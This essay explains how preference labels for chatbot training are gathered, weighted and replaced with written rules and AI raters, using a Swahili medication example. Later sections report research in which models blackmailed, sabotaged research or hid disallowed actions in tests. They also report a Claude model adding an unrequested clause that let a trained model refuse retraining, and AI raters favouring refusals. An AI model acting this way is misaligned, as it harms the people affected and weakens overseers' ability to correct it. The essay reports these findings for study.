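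labels needed = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the true share. The number is highest when p is 0.5, at about 96.

Labels from the same person tend to agree, so each one adds less information. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

m is the number of labels each annotator gives in the cell, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same annotator. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.1.

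| Labels per annotator | Design effect | Labels needed | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 125 | 32 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 394 | 13 |

The true correlation could be higher. If individual rates varied around 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, ρ would be 0.17. The developer would need 144 labels at 4 per person, or about 590 at 32 per person. The developer could estimate ρ by running a pilot in which each person labels several pairs.

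When annotators give different numbers of labels, m is the sum of their squared counts divided by the total number of labels. For the Swahili cell, with counts of 32, 5 and 3, m is 1,058/40, or about 26. The design effect is 3.5, so the 40 labels are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the margin of error is 29 percentage points.

Recruiting people costs money too. If recruiting and training one annotator costs as much as R labels, the cheapest number of labels per person is

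m = √( R · (1 − ρ) / ρ )

With R at 20 and ρ at 0.1, this comes to 17 people giving about 13 labels each. A margin of 10 points is still too wide to settle a close question. Halving it to 5 points takes four times as many labels, so a cell split 55 to 45 needs about 384 independent labels.

### Dividing a labelling budget

The invented dataset has almost enough labels to cover 600 cells with the required precision. If 20 of its 200 annotators could read each of ten languages, each cell would need nine labels from every annotator who reads its language. That makes 108,000 labels, and the dataset already has 100,000, so the shortage in Swahili comes mainly from how the work was divided.

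Equal quotas would still put many labels on questions that users rarely ask. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 independent labels on medication questions, and users ask 99% of these questions in English and 1% in Swahili. The developer would minimise the average squared error per question asked by making the number of labels in each language proportional to the square root of that language's share of questions.

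| Rule | English labels | Swahili labels | English margin | Swahili margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 990 | 10 | 3.1 points | 31 points |
| Square root of use | 909 | 91 | 3.3 points | 10 points |
| Equal quotas | 500 | 500 | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |

The square-root rule greatly improves the Swahili estimate and makes the English one only slightly worse. Where mistakes could cause serious harm, the developer can multiply a cell's use by the harm of an error before taking the square root.

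### Letting the model choose what to label

Active learning uses the current reward model to choose the next comparisons. A common method picks pairs that the model considers close to 50–50. Another picks pairs whose scores are least certain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that neither is quite right, because the developer mainly needs to know which answer people prefer. They look for pairs with the most remaining uncertainty:

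remaining uncertainty = confidence half-width − |estimated gap|

Suppose one cell has an estimated gap of 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another has a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval lies above zero, so people's preference is already clear. The second interval includes zero, so the next label should go to the second cell.

This can save a lot of labels when only a few questions are close. In Zhao and Jun's example with d unrelated kinds of comparison, one of which has a small gap ε, the number of labels needed grows like d/ε² when choosing the widest interval, but like d + 1/ε² under their rule. With 600 cells and a gap of 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, choosing the widest interval takes 60,000 labels and their rule takes 700. But the analysis assumes that no gap is zero. In a true tie, the rule would keep collecting labels,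 so a developer should set a limit for each cell.

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, chooses a set of comparisons for what they would reveal together. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the features in a reward model's last layer. The information in a set of comparisons is

information = Σ p(1 − p) · d · dᵀ

where d is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the predicted chance that the first wins. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this matrix, which makes the range of plausible feature weights as small as possible.

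In the earlier two-weight example, 1,000 English labels inform the shared weight s, and one Swahili label informs the Swahili weight t. Another English label would raise the determinant by 0.1%, while another Swahili label would double it. If the cells shared no features, the same criterion would give them equal quotas.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on HH-RLHF prompts, using answers from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. D-optimal designs gave the most accurate rankings for a given number of labels and the most stable results, especially with small batches and frequent retraining. Existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment tested how quickly a model learns one consistent set of preferences. The method also needs good features. If the last layer has no feature for t, the calculation can't show that Swahili labels are missing.

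### Measured gains from active selection

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested ways to choose which two answers to compare. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models, had an AI judge label one pair per prompt, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the labelled pairs. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, both for the resulting chatbot, averaged over four benchmarks, and for a reward model trained on the same pairs, tested on RewardBench 2.

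| How the pair was chosen | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be good (double Thompson sampling) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either of the last two methods outperformed ones trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match ones trained on the original full dataset. The savings apply only to labelling, because generating 30 answers per prompt takes a lot of computation.

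These results seem to conflict with Zhao and Jun's advice to label close comparisons because the two methods have different aims. Comparing a very good answer with a very bad one gives a model a clear signal about general quality, but it won't show whether Swahili-speaking parents prefer a dose or a referral when both answers are well written. Melikidze and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed, so their method wouldn't add questions to a cell that has few.

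The gains may also depend on having 30 different models to choose from. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection when the model being trained generated all the candidate answers. The method picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in the model's implied scores. This gave no consistent improvement over random selection, although each training cycle took about 20 times as long. But with Gemma 2B and one safety reward model, active selection left general benchmark scores unchanged, while random selection lowered them by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed. The study tested one selection method, on models with up to seven billion parameters.

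For a thin cell, these experiments support first setting a minimum number of labels and of people providing them, then using active selection for the rest of the budget. The experiments' benchmarks average over many questions, so an improvement in Swahili medication advice would barely change the scores.

### More varied answers can beat more labels

New labels provide little information about a preference if both answers take the same side. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, checked whether models' answers to everyday prompts reflected traditional values, such as religion and family custom, or survival values, which stress economic and physical security. When models generated four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one stressing survival.

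If a model gave a traditional answer to every prompt 4% of the time, four independent attempts would include at least one in 15% of sets:

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

Raising this to 60% would take 23 attempts. The researchers got the same improvement by instead asking one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60%, and of survival values to 53%. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably raise coverage.

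*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* then tested whether the variety helped models learn. For each prompt from PRISM, GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a target value, and the researchers used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices. The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target than the original model's.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
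|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular and rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. The prompts and the judge stayed the same, so the difference in answers is the most likely explanation. The experiment shows that a model can learn these preferences from varied answers, but because the judge consistently applied a single preference, it doesn't show how many human labels the model would need.

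Asking for diverse values can also introduce values unrelated to the question, as with the renewable-energy web host in Community Alignment. For the Swahili cell, it would be more useful to ask for one answer that states a dose and one that refers the parent.

### Caps and weights for prolific annotators

A developer can also reduce the influence of a few annotators without collecting anything new. The simplest way is a cap on how many labels from each person count in a cell. A gentler way is to give each label the weight

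weight = 1 / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

where m is the number of labels that person gave in the cell. With ρ at 0.1, each of the busiest Swahili annotator's 32 labels gets a weight of 0.24, while labels from the other two people get 0.71 and 0.83. If ρ is correct, these weights give the most precise estimate of the average preference.

The table shows what the cell's labels are worth in independent labels, both alone and after 32 new people add four each.

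| Treatment of the original 40 labels | Original labels only | With 32 new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Count all equally | 11 | 92 |
| Discard all | 0 | 98 |
| Keep at most five per person | 10 | 108 |
| Use the weights above | 14 | 112 |

Counting the old labels equally with the new ones makes the estimate less precise than discarding them, because one person would still supply 19% of the total. Capping each person's share fixes this once there are enough new people. In the original cell, a cap slightly lowers precision because there is nobody else to make up for the weight it removes.

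The weights can also reverse a result. In the earlier example, 22 of the 40 labels favoured stating a dose, and the busiest annotator gave 20 of those. If the other two annotators each chose the dose once, the weighted share for the dose is 46% instead of 55%. With β at 0.1, the trained model would state a dose about 19% of the time instead of 88%. The margin of error is still 26 points, so the data don't show which result is right, and a developer with only these labels should treat the question as open.

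Caps and weights based on volume also ignore how carefully people work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random:

observed share = η · p + (1 − η) / 2

When annotators sometimes choose at random, the share of labels favouring each response moves towards 50%. If they choose carefully only a fraction η of the time, detecting the same majority takes about 1/η² times as many labels, or four times as many when η is one half. A cap on labels per annotator could therefore make the data worse if it discards labels from a careful expert and keeps those from hurried newcomers.

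Annotators can legitimately disagree with an expert, so agreement with one is a poor test of care. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which would identify people who answer at random without penalising minority opinions. A careful person with very unusual preferences would still pass, so a developer needs both consistency checks and a limit on any one person's share of the labels.

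### Reweighting to match a population

If some groups are underrepresented, a developer can give each group the weight

weight for group g = share of the target population / share of the labels

Community Alignment's researchers wanted equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of their annotators in India were men. If labels were divided in the same way, women's labels would need a weight of 1.61 and men's 0.72. Unequal weights increase the variance, and the number of equally weighted labels with the same precision is

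effective labels = ( Σ w )² / Σ w²

Here the correction would reduce the effective number of labels by 14%. The loss grows quickly as a group's share of the labels falls below its share of the population. If half of the population supplied only 50 of 1,000 labels, each of those 50 would get a weight of 10, and the whole set would be only as informative as 190 equally weighted labels. If one person had given all 50, that person's choices would carry half of the total weight.

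The researchers instead recruited a second wave of annotators and selected balanced subsets. These contain 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators and roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They still don't match the targets for education, partly because every annotator had to know some English. Weighting can't make up for people who couldn't take part, such as those who knew no English. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the labelling tool.

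Giving a whole cell more weight has a similar drawback. In an isolated cell, counting every label ten times doesn't change the majority answer, but it makes the model fit that answer more closely. In the two-weight example, counting the single Swahili label ten times would raise the predicted chance of a referral from 81% to 96%, although the label is still one person's choice. Extra weight makes sense after a developer has collected labels from enough people, when the main risk is that English labels will outweigh theirs.

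### Discounting near-duplicate answers

Near-identical answers can also distort a reward model, even if every annotator has the same influence. Suppose a dataset has three answers to the paracetamol question and compares each pair equally often. The dose beats the referral 60% of the time and a refusal 65% of the time, while the referral beats the refusal 80% of the time. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these percentages, which can happen when annotators have different preferences.

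Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that in such cases a standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, which is essentially the Borda count, an old voting rule. The dose averages 62.5% against the other two answers and the referral averages 60%, so the dose ranks first. If someone adds a second refusal that differs from the first by a word or two, the dose's average becomes 63.3% and the referral's 66.7%. The referral now ranks first, although nobody's preference has changed.

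Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method can fail in this way however many labels it has. Their alternative gives each answer a weight w and multiplies the loss on each comparison by both answers' weights:

loss = −Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x preferred to y) · log σ( r(x) − r(y) ) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²

An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In their example, the possible answers form a square and the dataset has answers at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer leaves the pair with weights of 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the paracetamol example, the two refusals would share the weight that one had before, and the dose would stay in first place.

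The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-duplicates, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed. The researchers don't claim that duplicates are this harmful in ordinary datasets, and their proofs assume many comparisons between every pair of answers.

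The weights depend on how the developer measures distance. An embedding might place "give 10 ml" and "give 100 ml" close together, so the method would treat a safe dose and a dangerous one as near-copies. A nonsense example could get a large weight because nothing else is near it. The method also doesn't correct for prolific annotators, whose labels need separate weights.

### Keeping disagreement visible

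All of these weighting methods still produce one score per answer, which can't show whether people are indifferent to the answer or sharply divided over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which instead predicts a range of scores for each answer.

Suppose half of annotators give the dose a score of 3 and half give it −3. The dose then wins 50% of comparisons with an answer that everyone scores at 0, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The division becomes visible when the dose is compared with answers that are clearly better or worse.

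| Everyone's score for the other answer | Dose wins if everyone scores it 0 | Dose wins if scores are 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 63% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 37% |

A model can infer the spread from these flatter win rates. The developer can then subtract a penalty for spread from the average score to avoid divisive answers, or have the chatbot ask what the user wants. But inferring the spread requires comparing an answer with several others. If every pair in the Swahili cell compares a dose with a referral, the data can't distinguish the two cases.

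Personalised reward models go further and learn each person's preferences. With few labels per person, they have to rely partly on everyone else's. The best weight on a person's own average choice is

weight on own choices = m / ( m + (1 − ρ) / ρ )

With ρ at 0.1, this is 31% after four labels and 78% after 32. Personalisation therefore works best for heavy users, and Community Alignment suits it better than PRISM because each of its annotators made more comparisons. The measured benefit can be small. When Movva and colleagues adapted the most divisive feature in Community Alignment to individual annotators, predictions improved by at most about one percentage point. A personalised model still needs a default for new users, and can learn to flatter people who reward flattery.

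### Protecting the worst-off group

When a developer wants a single model for everyone, one option is to optimise it for the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first show why averaging can leave a minority behind. If several groups' preferences go into a single reward model, the trained chatbot falls short of the best model for a given group by at least

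shortfall ≥ constant · ε · (1 − share) / β²

where share is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups. The bound doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, and it rises as the group becomes smaller.

Their method sorts annotators into groups without using demographic information. It starts with several reward models, assigns annotators to the model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's result:

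maximise over π: minimum over groups u of [ average r_u − β · distance from the starting model ]

In one test with GPT-2, the majority of simulated reviewers preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that didn't reflect the preference for brevity. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method did better than existing ones on GPT-2 and on the seven-billion-parameter Tulu 2. But sorting annotators into groups requires enough labels from each person, and three annotators in a sparsely labelled part of the dataset aren't enough.

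Helping the worst-off group can also make everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 1% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. If we ignore the penalty for drift, the max-min solution gives B 82% of the time. Compared with always giving A, this raises the small group's average value from 0.10 to 0.18 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0.18.

This result also depends on the zero point of each group's scores, which preference labels don't determine. Adding the same constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry scores changes none of its predicted choices. But if 1 is added to both of the small group's scores, the majority becomes the worst-off group and the model always gives A. A developer who uses max-min therefore has to choose a common zero point for all groups, such as each group's average score for the starting model's answers.

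Group-robust optimisation avoids comparing scores and instead minimises the highest loss of any group:

minimise over models: maximum over groups g of loss_g

In practice, training repeatedly increases the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. A group can have a high loss just because its members disagree or don't care. Suppose 95% of one group prefer A, while the other group is split evenly. Averaging the two groups equally gives a 72.5% preference for A. But the lowest worst-group loss comes from a gap of zero, because any other gap makes the predictions worse for the divided group. The divided group would then cancel out the other group's strong preference.

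Subtracting the lowest loss achievable for each group largely fixes this, but estimating that loss takes many labels. If a small group has few annotators, the developer could be protecting the taste of one or two people. Requiring a minimum number of annotators per group and limiting how much other groups can lose would reduce that risk.

### What choices alone can't reveal

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no algorithm based only on pooled comparisons can always recover annotators' average scores, even with unlimited labels from two annotators about two answers. Suppose answer A wins 60% of the time overall. Both annotators might prefer it slightly, with a score gap of 0.41, or one might choose it 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, which gives an average gap of 2.8. More extreme preferences could produce the same 60%, so the possible error has no upper limit. Recording who gave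 each label would separate these two cases, but extremely strong preferences would still be hard to measure because they all produce choices close to 100%.

The majority can therefore favour an answer that serves people badly on average. Suppose 51 of 100 people value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, and the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins, although its average value is 0.26 and B's is 0.74. In social choice theory, a voting rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best answer's average value to the winner's. For a majority vote between two answers, the distortion is 3 when each person's values add up to 1.

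Giving each answer in proportion to its votes would raise the average value in this example to 0.50. In the earlier examples, policy training does this with β at 1 but not with β at 0.1. But varying the advice at random would be hard to defend for a question about a child's medicine.

Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would provide some of the missing information, but different people may use the same scale differently, and some may exaggerate to get their way.

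## Replacing scarce labels with written rules and AI raters

A developer who can't recruit enough Swahili speakers could write a rule about when a model should state a dose, then have an AI rater apply it to thousands of pairs of answers. This would supply enough labels, but they would depend on the people who wrote the rule, the people who checked the rater and what the rater had learned in training.

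### From Constitutional AI to rubrics

Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this method in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. People supplied about 135,000 labels on helpfulness, while an AI rater supplied about 183,000 on harmlessness. For each pair of answers, the researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked the rater which answer followed it better. They used the rater's probability as the label, so if the rater gave answer B a 60% probability, its label was 0.6 instead of 1.

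When the rater reasoned in writing first, it was nearly always certain. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because models trained without this limit gave more extreme answers. With the limit, a rater that always prefers the referral in a cell has the same effect as a 60–40 split among annotators. Policy training with β at 0.1 would still make the model refer the parent 98% of the time.

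Drawing principles at random also meant that a badly worded one affected only about a sixteenth of the labels, whereas it could affect every label if the rater read the same full document for each comparison.

Developers now also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. An AI rater decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is

score = Σ weight · (1 if the answer meets the criterion, otherwise 0)

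Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question gives three points for a correct dose and two for telling the parent to ask a health worker. An answer with only the dose then scores one point more than an answer with only the referral. If the rubric's author raises the referral's weight to four, the referral-only answer leads by one point, and with β at 0.1 that lead multiplies its odds against the dose-only answer by about 22,000. An answer that does both scores highest under either rubric, which labels comparing only a dose with a referral could not show.

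### A thousand labels from one rater

An AI rater can fill a cell with labels without adding many independent judgments. If a developer adds 4,000 labels from one AI rater to the 40 human labels in the Swahili cell, the effective number of annotators falls from 1.5 to 1.02. The rater's preferences could also differ from those of Swahili speakers in the same direction on every pair, because the rater isn't a randomly chosen Swahili speaker.

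A rule can also turn a near tie into a unanimous result. Swahili speakers might split 22 to 18 on whether to state a dose, but a rater applying a rule that favours referrals would choose the referral every time. The developer may have good reasons for the rule, but the new labels don't record the disagreement.

### The people who write the rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public set of rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which the company says directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three other people, several Claude models and "many other contributors".

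The groups that write these rules are probably no smaller than the group of about 20 crowdworkers who supplied 80% of HH-RLHF. Rule writers also discuss the wording with each other, whereas annotators usually judge alone. But most of the rule writers work for one company, and a group doesn't have to include, for example, a parent who speaks Swahili.

A written specification can change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

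A single clause in the training documents might change how a model behaves. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help produce documents that would train a model to accept correction. Claude added an unrequested clause allowing a model to decline changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on, although the technique worked for other beliefs. This was one informal experiment, so something other than the clause may explain the result.

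### Stress-testing the Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios to find places where rules conflict or leave room for interpretation. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as task adherence and responsible creativity. Language models then wrote requests that set two of these values against each other. One request was for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would "definitely" halve its IT costs.

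Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus rated the answers on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. The models' positions differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then had three AI raters check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios on which they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer. When the researchers read such cases, they found conflicts between rules. In one, complying with a request broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

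The rules did not fully cover other scenarios. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The raters found all the answers compliant, so a developer relying on compliance alone would get no preference data favouring the more useful ones.

The 9.7% is the share of cases where a majority of the raters objected to all five answers. If an objection from any one rater counts, the share rises to 49.4%. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users meet a contradiction. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

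### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI rater based on GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the AI rater about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is not an independent check of the rules, because the rater's earlier training included data on human preferences. It also measures the rater and the rules together, so when people disagree with a ranking, the rule may be unpopular or the rater may have misapplied the rule.

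About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Some lived in Kenya, but a parent there who read only Swahili could not have taken part.

A few people and models still decided what the responses meant. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the AI rater closer to the public's rankings. In another, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. The automated procedure missed participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the researcher noticed.

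OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and deferring or rejecting others. It did not check the final wording with the participants. The company explained that participants had judged prompts in isolation, without weighing wider risks such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair reason not to turn every popular answer into a rule, but it means OpenAI still makes the final decision.

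### Values inherited from pretraining

Two raters can read the same rule differently because of what they learned beforehand. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this in reward models built on different language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer.

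Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier comparison looked at two reward models from the same developer with the same preference training, and found that the Llama-based model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest while the Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest.

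Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on identical data to see how many labels would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With a larger dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but did not close a similar gap between Llama or Gemma models and those built on Qwen. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training included a step that may have preserved the original differences.

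One-word answers are a narrow test, and the researchers trained only models with two and three billion parameters. But the underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to words, and the difference generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters. If tens of thousands of general comparisons don't remove such a difference, 40 labels on Swahili medication questions are unlikely to override what the base model learned about medical advice.

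The experiment didn't test whether a written rule would make different raters agree. The raters in the Model Spec study were all given the same document, yet Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as problematic, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pretraining may explain some of this disagreement, and so may the different preference training each company used.

A model that writes training answers can also pass its traits to the model trained on them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two behaviours, blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates, largely to the model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, rewriting the answers with a different model removed these behaviours, while deleting the prompts did not.

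### AI raters compared with people

AI raters agree with each other, and with people, about as often as people agree among themselves.

| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | which of two answers was better | about 63% |
| Pairs of OpenAI's contractors | answers in the InstructGPT data | 73% |
| Clinicians | answers about mental health | 71–77% |
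| Pairs of AI raters | compliance with the Model Spec | 68–77% |
| Members of the public and an AI rater | answers to subjective prompts | about 80% |

These tasks differ, so the table can't show whether people or AI raters are more reliable. If these three raters had flagged answers at random, but just as often, they would have agreed about half the time. Their actual agreement is therefore only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

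An AI rater can have a similar agreement rate and still be consistently biased. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared three AI raters with human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs of answers. The AI raters favoured refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did. They also favoured detail and formality in academic advice, and marked down legal advice that recommended active steps such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. A rater with similar tendencies might favour the referral in the Swahili cell for reasons unrelated to the developer's rule.

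AI raters may be most useful where an answer has obvious faults. Djuhera and colleagues checked open datasets with a reward model, and its scores conflicted with fewer labels in the programming dataset than in the four general ones. They suggest that missing features and syntax errors make the better answer easier to identify. Advice on whether to send a parent to a distant clinic leaves more room for a rater's own preferences.

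Published agreement figures for AI raters in languages such as Swahili are hard to find. The results for reward models aren't encouraging, since ArmoRM did much worse even in Chinese, which has far more training text than Swahili. A developer who uses an AI rater because nobody has collected Swahili labels has no labels to check it against.

### Whether a few principles reach uncovered cases

A developer cannot write examples for every cell, so written principles have to work in cases nobody anticipated. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. Almost all the Claude 4 models' safety training had been ordinary chat, with few examples of a model using tools or acting on its own. In fictional tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

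| Extra training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

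In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so these examples were much less like the tests than the others were. Training on them still matched the best result with 1/28 of the text. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits.

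Claude wrote the scenarios and the advice given in answer to them, then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

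Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's reward model to choose examples of similar dilemmas. This worked even worse than the selection that had lowered misbehaviour to 15%. They think the reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in this setting. They explain the original misbehaviour in a similar way, suggesting that where safety training covers too little, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs.

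OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much less transfer. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs choosing good actions in fictional scenarios. The model chose better actions in multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On more realistic chat tests, it usually did no better than a model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs, and both generally matched or beat a model trained on neither. On tests of models acting as agents, the three were about equal on average.

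Differences between the experiments could explain the results. Anthropic's documents included its constitution and the reasons behind Claude's intended behaviour, while OpenAI tested an existing set of documents about AIs in fictional scenarios. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Anthropic found that its documents and later harmlessness training worked well together. Neither company tested whether principles help with a language or topic that has few preference labels.

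Results on a few tests may also overstate how widely alignment training generalizes. Seven months after Anthropic's earlier paper, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cited recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide disallowed actions.

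Lindsey's warning is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious training examples fixed little beyond the test. Their experiments give good evidence that a modest amount of well-explained advice can change behaviour in some distant cases, but a developer can't assume it has done so in a particular sparsely labelled cell without testing that cell.

### What written rules make easier to contest

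Suppose a developer writes the rule "Refer users to a professional when a question could involve serious harm." One AI rater might apply it to every question about medicine, while another might apply it only when a user describes an overdose. If the developer uses the rule to label 5,000 medication comparisons in each of ten languages, switching raters could reverse tens of thousands of labels, whereas replacing the busiest annotator in the Swahili cell could change at most 32.

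A written rule is much easier to correct than a set of scattered labels. A parent who lives a day's journey from a clinic can read a rule about medical advice and object to it, and the developer can then rewrite it and relabel every comparison. Nobody could find an equivalent policy by reading a few of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. OpenAI argues that publishing the intended behaviour helps people tell whether something a model does is a bug or intended, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable.

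A published rule doesn't show how a rater applied it. OpenAI says the Model Spec doesn't cover its whole training process or every internal policy distinction, so an outsider can object to the wording without knowing how much it affected the model. Releasing some of an AI rater's labels from parts of the dataset with few human labels would let other people check how the rater applied the rule and how much the rule affected the model.

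Before training, the developer can reword each important rule without changing its meaning and have AI raters built on different base models label the same pairs under each wording. If many labels change with the wording or the rater, the rule is too vague or the raters are too unreliable to replace the missing human labels. Swahili speakers should judge some of the pairs the raters disagree on and some they agree on, since the raters may share a bias.

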